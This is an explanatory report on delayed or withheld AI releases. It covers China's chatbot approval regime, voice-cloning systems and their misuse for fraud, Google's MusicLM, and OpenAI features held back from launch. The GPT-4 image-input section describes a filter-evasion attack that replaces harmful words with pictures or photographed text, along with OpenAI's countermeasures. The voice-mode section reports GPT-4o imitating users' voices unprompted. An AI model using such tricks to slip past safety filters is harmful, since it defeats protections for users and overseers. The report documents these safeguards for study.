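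The authorities also cut off the easiest ways to use ChatGPT. Several apps inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, had let people use it without a foreign phone number or a VPN to get round the country's internet controls. CNN's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023) reports that these apps shut down in late February, two of them citing violations of unnamed laws. On 22 February, regulators told Alibaba and Tencent not to offer access to ChatGPT, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Companies reportedly already had to notify regulators before offering a similar service of their own.

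### Ernie Bot's launch and the first approvals

Baidu introduced Ernie Bot in March 2023 with a scripted video (Fortune, 2023). This suggests that the company did not yet trust the model in a live demonstration, so it may have needed some of the months before approval to keep working on it.

Government approval seems to have been the last obstacle for several companies, because they opened their chatbots on the day it came. DW's *China* (2023) reports that the start-ups Baichuan and Zhipu followed Baidu on 31 August. ijiwei, relaying China Daily, adds TikTok's owner ByteDance, SenseTime, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023) describes the group as a mix of major and fledgling technology companies. China Daily did not name Alibaba or Tencent, which were also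 developing chatbots.

Ernie Bot's holding time is 168 days, but its matching time depends on the country. Outside China, people had been using ChatGPT for 106 days when Baidu presented Ernie Bot, so the matching time is minus 106 days. Inside China, apart from ChatYuan, which was online for only a few days, the first comparable public chatbots opened on the same day as Ernie Bot, so Baidu's wait gave no domestic competitor a head start.

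### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

China had two relevant rules before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first, in force from March 2022, covered algorithms that recommend content. It created a registry where companies had to file details of any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, no later than ten working days after launching the service. The second covered "deep synthesis", the official term for machine-generated text, images, sound and video. Regulators completed it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release (Sheehan, 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*).

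The CAC published a draft rule for generative AI, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 11 April 2023. The Chinese central government issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
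| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every provider, before offering a public service | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure accuracy and objectivity | Provider takes effective measures to increase them |
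| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline for retraining |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No amount of its own |

The change on accuracy mattered most, because no developer could guarantee that a language model would never invent a fact. Sheehan called the draft's requirement "potentially insurmountable". An early version would also have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. Chinese developers had relied on models and data that included foreign websites such as Wikipedia, and training without them would have set the companies back by months, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Dropping the clause on users' identity probably changed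 less, since the deep synthesis rule already required users to register under their real names.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, attributes the softer text partly to ChatGPT, which had convinced Chinese leaders that their companies were behind. The economy was also weak, with youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023. Chinese scholars held round tables and published proposed changes, and technology companies lobbied quietly. Baidu, which already had a chatbot waiting for approval, was prominent among these companies.

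### How approval works

The final text dropped the requirement that the assessment come before the launch, but regulators still insisted on this in practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that regulators made registration more like licensing by refusing to accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the approval process, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. A company first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the product is for the public, the company must then make a second filing for the model, including a report on its own safety tests, the questions it used, and a list of the keywords it blocks. It also gives test accounts to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China.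 Officials, or outside agencies working for them, try the model and report what they dislike, and the company fine-tunes it and submits it again. A company cannot formally fail, but these rounds of testing and resubmission can continue for a long time.

The interviews were held between April and June 2024, and the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another. Companies approved in August 2023 may have gone through a less settled version of the process. Some lawyers that summer called it "security assessment 2.0" because officials had fallen back on an older type of assessment that also involved the police.

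Companies in the first group also had no published pass mark for generative models. A Chinese standards body first proposed one in October 2023. The draft required that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable and that more than 90% of answers to sensitive questions, on subjects such as ideology and race, be acceptable.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets the current test. It lists 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs must contain none of them. A company must also reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The model must answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse all political questions. CSET,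 which published the English translation, finds it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete so hard and replace models so quickly.

These tests mainly cover what a chatbot says to the public. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that Chinese rules focus on information control and data protection, while California's new AI law requires companies to plan for a system that escapes human control or causes many deaths. So a long wait for approval in China is little evidence that anyone has checked a model for the dangers that worried OpenAI or Anthropic.

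### What companies could do while they waited

Baidu used the simplest option, a test limited to invited users. This gave the company some feedback, but far less than a public launch would have.

The final text also exempted companies and research institutions that developed or used generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could keep training its model, use it internally, or sell it to a business for that business's staff to use. But the rule counts access through an API as a service, and a shop that put the model into a public app would be offering it to the public. Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes asked for filings even on products meant only for businesses. Business products still faced much lower hurdles, and Bit Wise expected some companies to concentrate on such products.

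Developers could also distribute a model by publishing its weights, as Zhipu did with a small model, ChatGLM-6B. The weights were not themselves a public service, so whoever built a public chatbot with them had to seek approval. This gap in the approval system is small if the aim is to control what millions of people read in a popular app, but it matters more if the aim is to keep a capability from individuals.

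A company could also launch first outside China, where it didn't need Chinese approval. Baidu did not do this with Ernie Bot, which was still unavailable abroad when it opened to the public in China, according to the Oman Observer's *China's Baidu rolls out ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to the public*.

### Why the delay held

Google abandoned its caution within weeks of ChatGPT's release because a competitor could take its users. Baidu faced much less of that pressure because the same rule bound every domestic competitor and the government kept foreign chatbots out of the ordinary market. The Interim Measures let the CAC have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules. People with a VPN could still use ChatGPT, but a Chinese company could not lose most of its potential customers that way.

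The government could also punish a company that launched before getting approval, and ChatYuan and the WeChat apps had already disappeared quickly. A voluntary policy carries no such penalty. American companies did not need government approval to launch a chatbot in 2023, and the US government did not restrict releases until June 2026.

Chinese companies could still fall behind technically while they were protected from foreign products. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users within two months of its launch, and their conversations were useful to OpenAI. When Ernie Bot opened to the public, Baidu's chairman, Robin Li, said that feedback from hundreds of millions of people would improve the underlying model (TechNode, 2023). Li was promoting a product, but if he was right, Baidu had gone more than five months without most of that feedback.

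Compliance still took work after approval. When Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of at least half a dozen sets of AI rules and said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant.

Other evidence suggests the delay did limited harm. In June 2023, while still waiting for approval, Baidu claimed that Ernie had overtaken the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in general ability and GPT-4 on several Chinese-language tasks. These claims are not strong evidence of quality, since Baidu was describing its own model and the second claim rested on a test by a state newspaper, but Baidu was clearly still improving Ernie. Chinese companies were also already behind before the CAC wrote its draft, and the New York Times describes access to advanced chips as their dominant concern, with regulation as a further constraint. The same approval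 system was in place in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which the Carnegie Endowment places at the global frontier.

DeepSeek's success shows that the approval system did not keep Chinese developers permanently behind, but the wait in 2023 probably lost Baidu several months of feedback and consumer business. Chips and the earlier American lead explain more of the technical gap than the delay does.

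### The approval system in 2026

Regulators approved more than 40 models in the first six months, according to *China approves over 40 AI models for public use*, a Reuters report carried by Zee Business. The system has grown quickly since. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Cybersecurity 2026* that generative products still need both filings. An app that merely connects to an approved model needs only a local registration.

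The Cyberspace Administration of China published the latest official count on 20 November 2026, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*. Earlier counts appear in Digital Policy Alert, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

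| Date | Services with a completed filing | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The totals are not counts of Chinese models or companies. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and found that a family of models usually has a single entry. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one.

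Qian estimates that approval usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service built on an existing one. These figures may be too low, because regulators publish only successful filings, which leaves out companies still revising their models. Ernie Bot's wait of five and a half months was slightly longer than usual, but for most of that time the final rule was not yet in force. The first approvals came 16 days after it took effect.

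Most new versions of an approved model do not appear in the registry, and the CAC recorded only one amended filing in September and October 2026. An established developer therefore seems to face the long wait only once, when it first enters the market, and can then update its model about as quickly as an American competitor. It is less clear whether officials see those updates before the public does. Bit Wise describes continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, but found no formal procedure for checking each version.

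## Voice cloning and music generators held back, 2016 to 2026

A voice-cloning model generates speech that sounds like a particular person. Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each built such a model between 2016 and 2024 and kept it from the public. Unlike Baidu, they were not made to wait by a regulator. But the start-up ElevenLabs began offering voice cloning to anyone in January 2023, 14 months before OpenAI announced its own system, so OpenAI could not keep the technology scarce. Google also withheld its music generator MusicLM in January 2023, over worries about copied music, and opened it that May.

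### How a model copies a voice

Earlier cloning systems usually needed extra training on the new voice or a specially designed component to represent it, and they did badly with voices they had not met before. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, describe a simpler method. Their Microsoft model, VALL-E, treats speech much as GPT-2 treated text, by predicting what comes next. It needs three seconds of someone's voice:

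1. An audio compression program cuts each second of the sample into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight codes. The first code captures broad features such as who is speaking, and the others add finer detail. Three seconds of speech become 225 slices, or 1,800 codes.
2. Another program converts the words of the sample, followed by the new text, into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.
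3. A language model receives these phonemes and the first code of every slice in the sample. It continues the series of codes, as if the same speaker had gone on to read the new text.
4. A second model fills in the other seven codes for each new slice.
5. The compression program turns the finished codes back into sound.

VALL-E can clone the voices of people it wasn't trained on because it learned from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, read by about 7,000 people. Six native speakers rated its output from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original voice. VALL-E averaged 4.38, compared with 4.5 for real recordings of the same people and 3.45 for YourTTS, an older model whose weights were already public. VALL-E scored only 3.81 on a second set of speakers with more varied accents, and it sometimes dropped or repeated words.

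Many people have posted a few seconds of speech online, so a fraudster can often find a sample without contacting the victim. VALL-E also reproduced the emotion and echo in a recording, which would make a fake call from a relative asking for help more convincing. Some banks have accepted a voice as proof of identity, and in 2023 a journalist got into his own bank account with a clone of his voice.

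### VoCo, VALL-E and Voicebox

Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a voice-synthesis system, at a company event in November 2016. The Next Web's *Adobe’s upcoming audio tool lets you synthesize speech in anyone’s voice* (2016) reported that VoCo needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech, after which a user could edit what the person had said. The article predicted that the tool would lead to many new scams. Adobe had not promised a product, and by January 2018 customers were asking what had become of VoCo.

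Adobe may have feared misuse, but VoCo may also have been unfinished. According to Princeton Engineering, university researchers working on VoCo were still trying to make new words fit smoothly into a recording and to produce longer phrases and whole sentences. One of them, Finkelstein, said such software raised important questions about how to treat recordings that someone might have altered, but he did not give this as a reason to withhold it.

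In January 2023, Microsoft published a paper and audio samples for VALL-E, its voice-cloning model, but did not release the model. The paper warned that people could use VALL-E to impersonate someone or fool a voice-identification system, and suggested building a detector for its output.

Microsoft described a successor in *VALL-E 2* (2024) and claimed it was the first system of its kind to match human speech. Microsoft based the claim on two sets of test recordings, on which VALL-E 2 scored better than the real speakers for accuracy, naturalness and similarity. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls the model "purely a research project" that the company had no plans to put in a product or open to the public. It adds that any wider use should include a way to confirm that the speaker has agreed and a detector for synthetic speech.

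Keeping the weights private stopped people from downloading VALL-E, but the paper contained most of what a capable team needed to build something similar. Microsoft had used an existing collection of audiobook recordings, an existing compression program and 16 graphics processors. OpenAI had been in a similar position in 2019, when students used GPT-2's published method to reproduce the model.

Meta also withheld a speech model, Voicebox, in 2023. Digital Trends groups it with VALL-E 2 and ElevenLabs' voices as systems with similar aims.

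### ElevenLabs' first week

ElevenLabs, founded by former employees of Google and Palantir, released a test version of its speech software on 23 January 2023, according to Harrison Dupré. Vice reported that people could sign up quickly and clone a voice from a clean recording of more than one minute.

Six days later, users of the web forum 4chan were posting fake celebrity recordings. In one, a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*, and in another, a copy of the commentator Ben Shapiro's voice made racist remarks about a member of Congress. One post that collected the clips included a link to ElevenLabs' software. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) found forum users who said the company had banned them.

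ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases the next day. It said it could trace any recording to the account that made it, and considered checking identity documents or reviewing every cloning request by hand. By 1 February it had announced milder measures. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) lists an end to custom voices for free users, a tool for detecting generated speech, and bans for accounts reported for harmful content.

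VALL-E's matching time is therefore less than a month if ElevenLabs' service was comparable. The service was comparable for copying a celebrity's voice, since hours of celebrities' speech are online, but less so for copying a private person whose only available recording was a short voicemail greeting.

### Voice Engine

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a system that could clone a voice from a 15-second sample, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), published that June, explains that the model uses diffusion, as DALL-E 2 did for pictures, to approximate how the speaker would read a given text.

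OpenAI had developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and had used it in ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023 and in a text-to-speech API since November. Both products offered only preset voices based on professional actors. OpenAI was therefore withholding only the function that let customers supply their own samples. It later restricted GPT-4o's speech to preset voices too.

| System | Announced or launched | Speech needed | Who could clone a voice |
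|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo (Adobe) | November 2016 | About 20 minutes | No public access |
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | 3 seconds | No public access |
| ElevenLabs | January 2023 | Over 1 minute | Anyone who signed up |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | March 2024 | 15 seconds | Selected partners |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft) | June 2024 | 3 to 10 seconds in its demonstrations | No public access |

OpenAI began testing Voice Engine privately with partners in late 2023. One partner, HeyGen, used it to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used it to recreate the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had recorded for a school project. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the recordings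 and monitored how partners used the system.

OpenAI said it had not released its voice-cloning system widely because of the risk of misuse, a particular concern in an election year. It said any widely released system, whether from OpenAI or anyone else, should check that speakers were knowingly adding their voices and should refuse to copy the voices of prominent people on a list. It set no date for a wide release. Jeff Harris, who worked on OpenAI's products, told TechCrunch that the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and have protections in place.

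### What OpenAI could still achieve by waiting

Voice Engine's matching time is minus 431 days, counting from ElevenLabs' launch. ElevenLabs was one of many such services, and the security company Recorded Future (2023) found that many were free and the others rarely cost more than $5 a month. Withholding Voice Engine therefore could not stop people from cloning voices with another service.

By restricting Voice Engine, OpenAI could still avoid making the problem worse. Like DALL-E 2's rules on faces, the restriction could stop people who would not look for another tool. Voice Engine also needed about a quarter as much speech as ElevenLabs had asked for at launch, which mattered most for people with few recordings online. These benefits would shrink as other services improved, and OpenAI did not estimate their size.

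OpenAI also hoped that the preview would lead others to prepare. It urged banks to stop using voices to protect accounts, and called for public education, policies to protect people's voices and better ways to trace recordings. It had been showing a prototype to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023. This work was useful, but OpenAI could have done it while selling the product, and a warning about a future danger was less persuasive when criminals already had the tools. A commentator for GZERO Media doubted that OpenAI needed a limited test to understand the risks, since fraudsters were already imitating children's voices to get money from their parents.

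OpenAI could use the test to learn something narrower, such as whether consent rules and watermarks worked in real products. The test also let a few hospitals and charities use the model before OpenAI had solved these problems for everyone.

OpenAI gave up sales that its competitors were making, which is fairly good evidence that it wanted to avoid misuse or the scandal that might follow. The two motives are hard to separate. A faked politician's voice would have damaged OpenAI far more in 2024 than the 4chan recordings had damaged a little-known start-up in 2023. But the election cannot have been the main obstacle to release, because OpenAI kept the restriction long after the vote.

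### Evidence of harm and weak safeguards

In January 2024, two months before the preview, American voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden. The US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal in February, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. Only a few partners had access to Voice Engine's cloning function at the time, so the caller almost certainly used a different tool.

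Nobody has a good count of the fraud that cloned voices have made possible. In a 2026 complaint about the voice company Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America cites FBI figures for 2025 of more than 201,000 older fraud victims and $7.7 billion in losses. Those figures cover every kind of scam, so they don't show how much of the fraud involved voice cloning.

There is better evidence on how easily someone can clone a voice without permission. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reported a test of six products in which testers tried to copy an employee's voice from existing audio. Four products, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only required the testers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

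The other two companies had better checks. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got around this requirement by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a consent statement aloud. An impostor could fake the statement by first cloning the voice with another company's product, so Descript's check depended partly on its competitors' checks.

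The test was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on what companies said about themselves and that some did not reply. It showed that several well-known products lacked a basic check, but did not measure how often people abused them. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also asked new users for only a name and an email address. The report's author told him that freely available cloning software complicated matters, but that safeguards at companies were still worthwhile. This seems right, since many fraudsters will choose the easiest tool.

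### Custom voices in 2026

OpenAI now sells much of what it withheld in 2024, but only to customers it accepts. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to OpenAI's Custom Voices but still limited them to eligible customers for safety reasons. When OpenAI launched a new speech model for developers in September 2026, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) still directed anyone who wanted a custom voice to the company's sales team.

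According to OpenAI's current guide for developers, the speaker records a fixed sentence of consent in one of 16 languages and then a sample of up to 60 seconds. OpenAI rejects the request if the two voices do not match, and an organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. This procedure is close to the speaker check that OpenAI called for in 2024. As with Descript, someone could presumably use a clone from another service to produce the consent recording, so OpenAI has a reason to keep vetting customers as well.

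On 16 October 2026, OpenAI let all API customers create voices from a written description, according to Menow's *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d’IA à partir d’une simple description*. Customers can ask for a warm adult voice with an American accent, for example, but they cannot upload a recording, and OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person. This does not count as a general release of voice cloning, so OpenAI was still holding back Voice Engine on that date, after at least 931 days.

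Competitors have been less selective. xAI lets developers create up to 30 custom voices for free and use them immediately. ElevenLabs is also winning customers for ordinary synthetic speech. Snell (2026), in *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, describes moving his audio newsletter to ElevenLabs after OpenAI announced it would shut off three older speech models in January 2027.

### MusicLM and MusicGen

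Google's MusicLM generated several minutes of music from a written description. *MusicLM* (2023), published in January, said Google had no plans to release the model "at this point". Its researchers had tested how far the model memorised its training music, and they wanted more work on the risk of misusing creative content. They also worried that the model would reflect biases in its training data and serve some musical cultures badly or appropriate their work.

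A person who clones a voice usually intends to imitate someone, but a music generator can copy a song without its user knowing. The musician or record company whose song was copied may then have a legal claim against the developer. Google therefore had a legal as well as an ethical reason for caution, although the paper presented the study as responsible development.

Google opened MusicLM to the public in May 2023, the month it dropped Bard's waiting list. It had held the model back for about four months. Meta released a comparable generator, MusicGen, with downloadable weights in June, about five months after Google announced MusicLM. MusicGen's release cannot explain Google's decision, because it came afterwards. The decision fits better with Google's general hurry to release AI products after ChatGPT.

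Meta's researchers had also found copying in MusicGen but published the model anyway. They reported both exact and partial memorisation, according to *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024).

Music generators do not inevitably copy their training data, at least not at a level that researchers can detect. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) describes how the developers of a later open model searched its output, including the results of 11,000 random prompts, for passages close to the training data. They listened to the closest matches and reported finding no memorised music. A developer can run this kind of check before release, whereas OpenAI's main worry about Voice Engine was how customers would use a model that worked as intended.

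## Functions and weights OpenAI held back from its launches, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI left other working functions out of its products besides voice cloning. In 2023 it launched GPT-4 without image input, and in 2024 it launched GPT-4o without the new voice mode or image generator it had just shown. In 2025 it twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. A company gives up less by withholding a function than by withholding a whole model, because it can sell the rest in the meantime. Its motives are also harder to identify, and OpenAI often gave several reasons for the same decision.

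| Function | Shown | First comparable rival | OpenAI's release | Matching time | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's image input | 14 March 2023 | Google's Bard, 13 July 2023 | 25 September 2023 | 121 days | 195 days |
| GPT-4o's voice mode | 13 May 2024 | Google's Gemini Live, 13 August 2024 | 24 September 2024 | 92 days | 134 days |
| GPT-4o's image generation | 13 May 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 303 days | 316 days |

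The release dates are those on which OpenAI began offering each function to paying customers in general.

### GPT-4's image input

GPT-4 could already answer questions about pictures when OpenAI launched it in March 2023. In one example, it explained the joke in a photo of an iPhone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port. But OpenAI released only text input and gave the image function to a single partner, Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company had finished training the version with vision in 2022.

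At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave two reasons for the wait. In a TechCrunch interview carried by LBCI as *Interview with OpenAI’s Greg Brockman* (2023), he said the company had to settle its policy on facial recognition and pictures of people, and that the rollout would be "slow and intentional". *GPT-4 Has Landed* reports that he said during the launch livestream that OpenAI was still making the function faster.

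A third reason, a shortage of chips, emerged that spring. Raza Habib, who ran the London start-up Humanloop, published an account of what Altman had said about OpenAI's plans. The post disappeared, but Fortune China (2023) reports that an archived copy circulated online. Readwise's copy, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, states that OpenAI could not extend image input to everyone until it had more graphics chips, and that it planned to do so in 2024. The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia* reports that the same shortage held back a version of GPT-4 that could read longer texts. This explanation is plausible because OpenAI had warned at the launch that it expected to be short of capacity even for text.

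Two other companies offered image input before OpenAI did. *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) announced on 13 July that people could add images to their prompts in Google's chatbot. Five days later, Microsoft's *Furthering our AI ambitions* (2023) announced that anyone could upload images to Bing Chat, which analysed them with GPT-4. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, therefore released the withheld function ten weeks before OpenAI did. It had also put GPT-4 into Bing before the model's official launch. This does not disprove the shortage of chips, because Microsoft could choose to use its own chips for Bing.

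Microsoft's launch weakens the argument that faces required such a long delay. Bing blurred faces in uploaded pictures, so a developer could release image input and withhold only what it revealed about people.

OpenAI used the time for testing. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the function through Be My Eyes between March and early August. By September, the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. More than a thousand other testers used the function over three months. One blind tester said the function had confidently described a dish that was not on the menu, but Be My Eyes found that such errors became rarer and less serious during the test.

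Some of the new safeguards dealt with attacks that text filters would miss. A user might replace the word "kill" in a request with a picture of a knife, so that neither the text nor the picture was harmful alone. OpenAI used GPT-4 to find the most harmful phrases in its existing test requests, replaced them with pictures, and trained the model to refuse the resulting requests. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in internal tests. Users could also upload a picture of a written request, so OpenAI ran a program that extracted any text from an image and passed it to the usual filters.

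### Recognising faces

GPT-4 could name some people in photographs, mainly public figures such as those with a Wikipedia page, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald in July 2023. It could identify Altman but not other OpenAI employees. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, said it might give the wrong name to someone who was only slightly famous.

Google had faced a similar choice by 2011, when its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said it had built face-search technology and withheld it. Smaller companies later sold face search. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web and let police search them by face, and PimEyes offered face searches to the public. Biometric Update notes that GPT-4, unlike these tools, did not search the internet for matching faces, and that both companies had drawn criticism for how they collected data.

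OpenAI's restriction on identifying people, like DALL-E 2's rules on faces, could deter only those who would not look for another tool. It also protected the company, since Illinois and European countries require consent for the use of biometric data such as a faceprint, and a product that named strangers could have brought lawsuits. OpenAI also worried about the model guessing people's gender or emotions. The restriction may have outlasted the delay because safety and legal reasons both favoured it.

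OpenAI released image input in September. In the company's tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. OpenAI had also trained it to refuse to answer questions about a person's race or age, or to make unsupported guesses, such as which of two people looked more dangerous. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

Much of the burden fell on blind users. Jonathan Mosen, an early tester in New Zealand, had used the app to tell shampoo from shower gel in a hotel bathroom. When it stopped describing faces, he felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. Other testers made the same argument about their friends, families and own pictures. OpenAI worked on letting the app describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to find a way for blind people to identify others too.

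### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice abilities on 13 May 2024 but released only text and image input and text output that day. It said the other features, including audio, needed work on infrastructure, usability and safety over the following weeks and months. ChatGPT had been able to talk since September 2023, but it needed three models: one to transcribe the user's words, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. GPT-4o handled sound directly. It answered in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person, and could change its tone or sing.

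OpenAI had planned to give the voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June, but on 25 June it postponed the release by a month. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google (2024), OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, as well as the user experience and the systems needed to serve millions of people in real time. Only the first of these is clearly a safety reason. BNN Bloomberg called the delay a possible setback in an increasingly crowded field.

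The timeline of outside testing suggests that OpenAI showed the voice mode too early. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers examined successive versions from early March to late June, and they used the voice mode in the actual phone app only in the last of four rounds. The May demonstration came in the middle of this testing and a day before Google's annual developer conference, which gave OpenAI a reason to show something it could not yet ship.

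In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began imitating the user's voice without being asked. It was presumably continuing the voice in its input, as VALL-E does by design. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only preset voices recorded with actors. It also built a separate classifier that checked the audio as the model produced it and ended the conversation if the voice changed.

In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. About 4% of its alarms in English were false, and 5% in other languages, so it sometimes ended harmless conversations. OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices, which raised its rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. To avoid copyright claims, OpenAI blocked music and told the model not to sing during the limited test, which left one of its more striking abilities out of the demonstration. Testers found signs that background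 noise, echoes and interruptions made the safeguards less reliable.

OpenAI also tested whether a talking model could change political opinions, a worry in an election year. More than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race took part. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. The effects had almost vanished a week later. OpenAI rated the voice mode a low risk for persuasion, so it had little reason to delay the launch further over this concern.

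A small group of subscribers got the voice mode at the end of July, and paying customers in general got it on 24 September. Google had opened Gemini Live to its subscribers in August, and the French laboratory Kyutai had put Moshi, a less capable talking model, online in July. Neither seems to have changed OpenAI's schedule, because OpenAI had said in June that the full release would come in the autumn.

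### The Sky voice

OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's five preset voices, while users were waiting for the new mode. Neowin reports that the company had received submissions from more than 400 actors for the five voices. After the demonstration in May, many people thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson called it "eerily similar" to her own voice, according to Grantham-Philips (2024), and OpenAI said it would stop using Sky.

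Altman had approached Johansson about working with OpenAI. In a statement in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), he said the company had cast Sky's actor before contacting Johansson, had never intended the voice to resemble hers, and was pausing its use out of respect. The company faced a possible legal claim and public embarrassment, and acted within days. The public had been able to use Sky since 2023, so this was a rollback rather than a delay. OpenAI did not cite the dispute when it postponed the voice mode in June.

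### GPT-4o's image generation

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4o in May 2024 also included pictures that the model had made itself, without passing the request to DALL-E. During the third round of testing that spring, outside testers had a version that could produce images. But OpenAI did not release the function until 25 March 2025, and it never explained the ten-month delay beyond its general remarks about infrastructure, usability and safety.

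Google had opened an experimental version of image generation in Gemini 2.0 Flash to developers 13 days earlier. OpenAI is unlikely to have built and tested its safeguards in that time, but Google's launch may have affected when OpenAI stopped refining the product.

OpenAI's release included filters on requests and finished images, stricter rules for pictures of children, and hidden data that labelled each file as AI-generated. It was otherwise more permissive than before, and let users make realistic pictures of adult public figures, who could ask OpenAI to block images of themselves. Fear of faked photographs of politicians was probably not OpenAI's main reason for waiting, since it relaxed its rule on public figures the same day it released a better image generator.

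Capacity and quality are more likely explanations. Demand was so high that OpenAI limited use and made free users wait about another week, and Altman joked that the company's chips were melting. But OpenAI had enough chips to launch its video generator, Sora, in December 2024, so a shortage probably does not explain the whole delay.

### Browsing, the text watermark and deep research

On 3 July 2023, OpenAI switched off a test feature that let ChatGPT read web pages for subscribers, because users could get it to reproduce the full text of an article. OpenAI said it wanted to do right by content owners. Some of the articles were behind paywalls, so the publishers had a commercial complaint and perhaps a legal one. Browsing returned 86 days later, on 27 September, with a way for websites to block it. Bing's chatbot could search the web throughout that period.

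OpenAI never released its text watermark, which was a safeguard. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word. A watermark uses a secret key to slightly favour some of those choices, leaving a pattern that readers will not notice but a detector with the key can find. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's method was 99.9% effective on long enough passages and had been ready for about a year. The method was far more effective than the detector OpenAI had built for GPT-2, which had to recognise machine-written text without a watermark.

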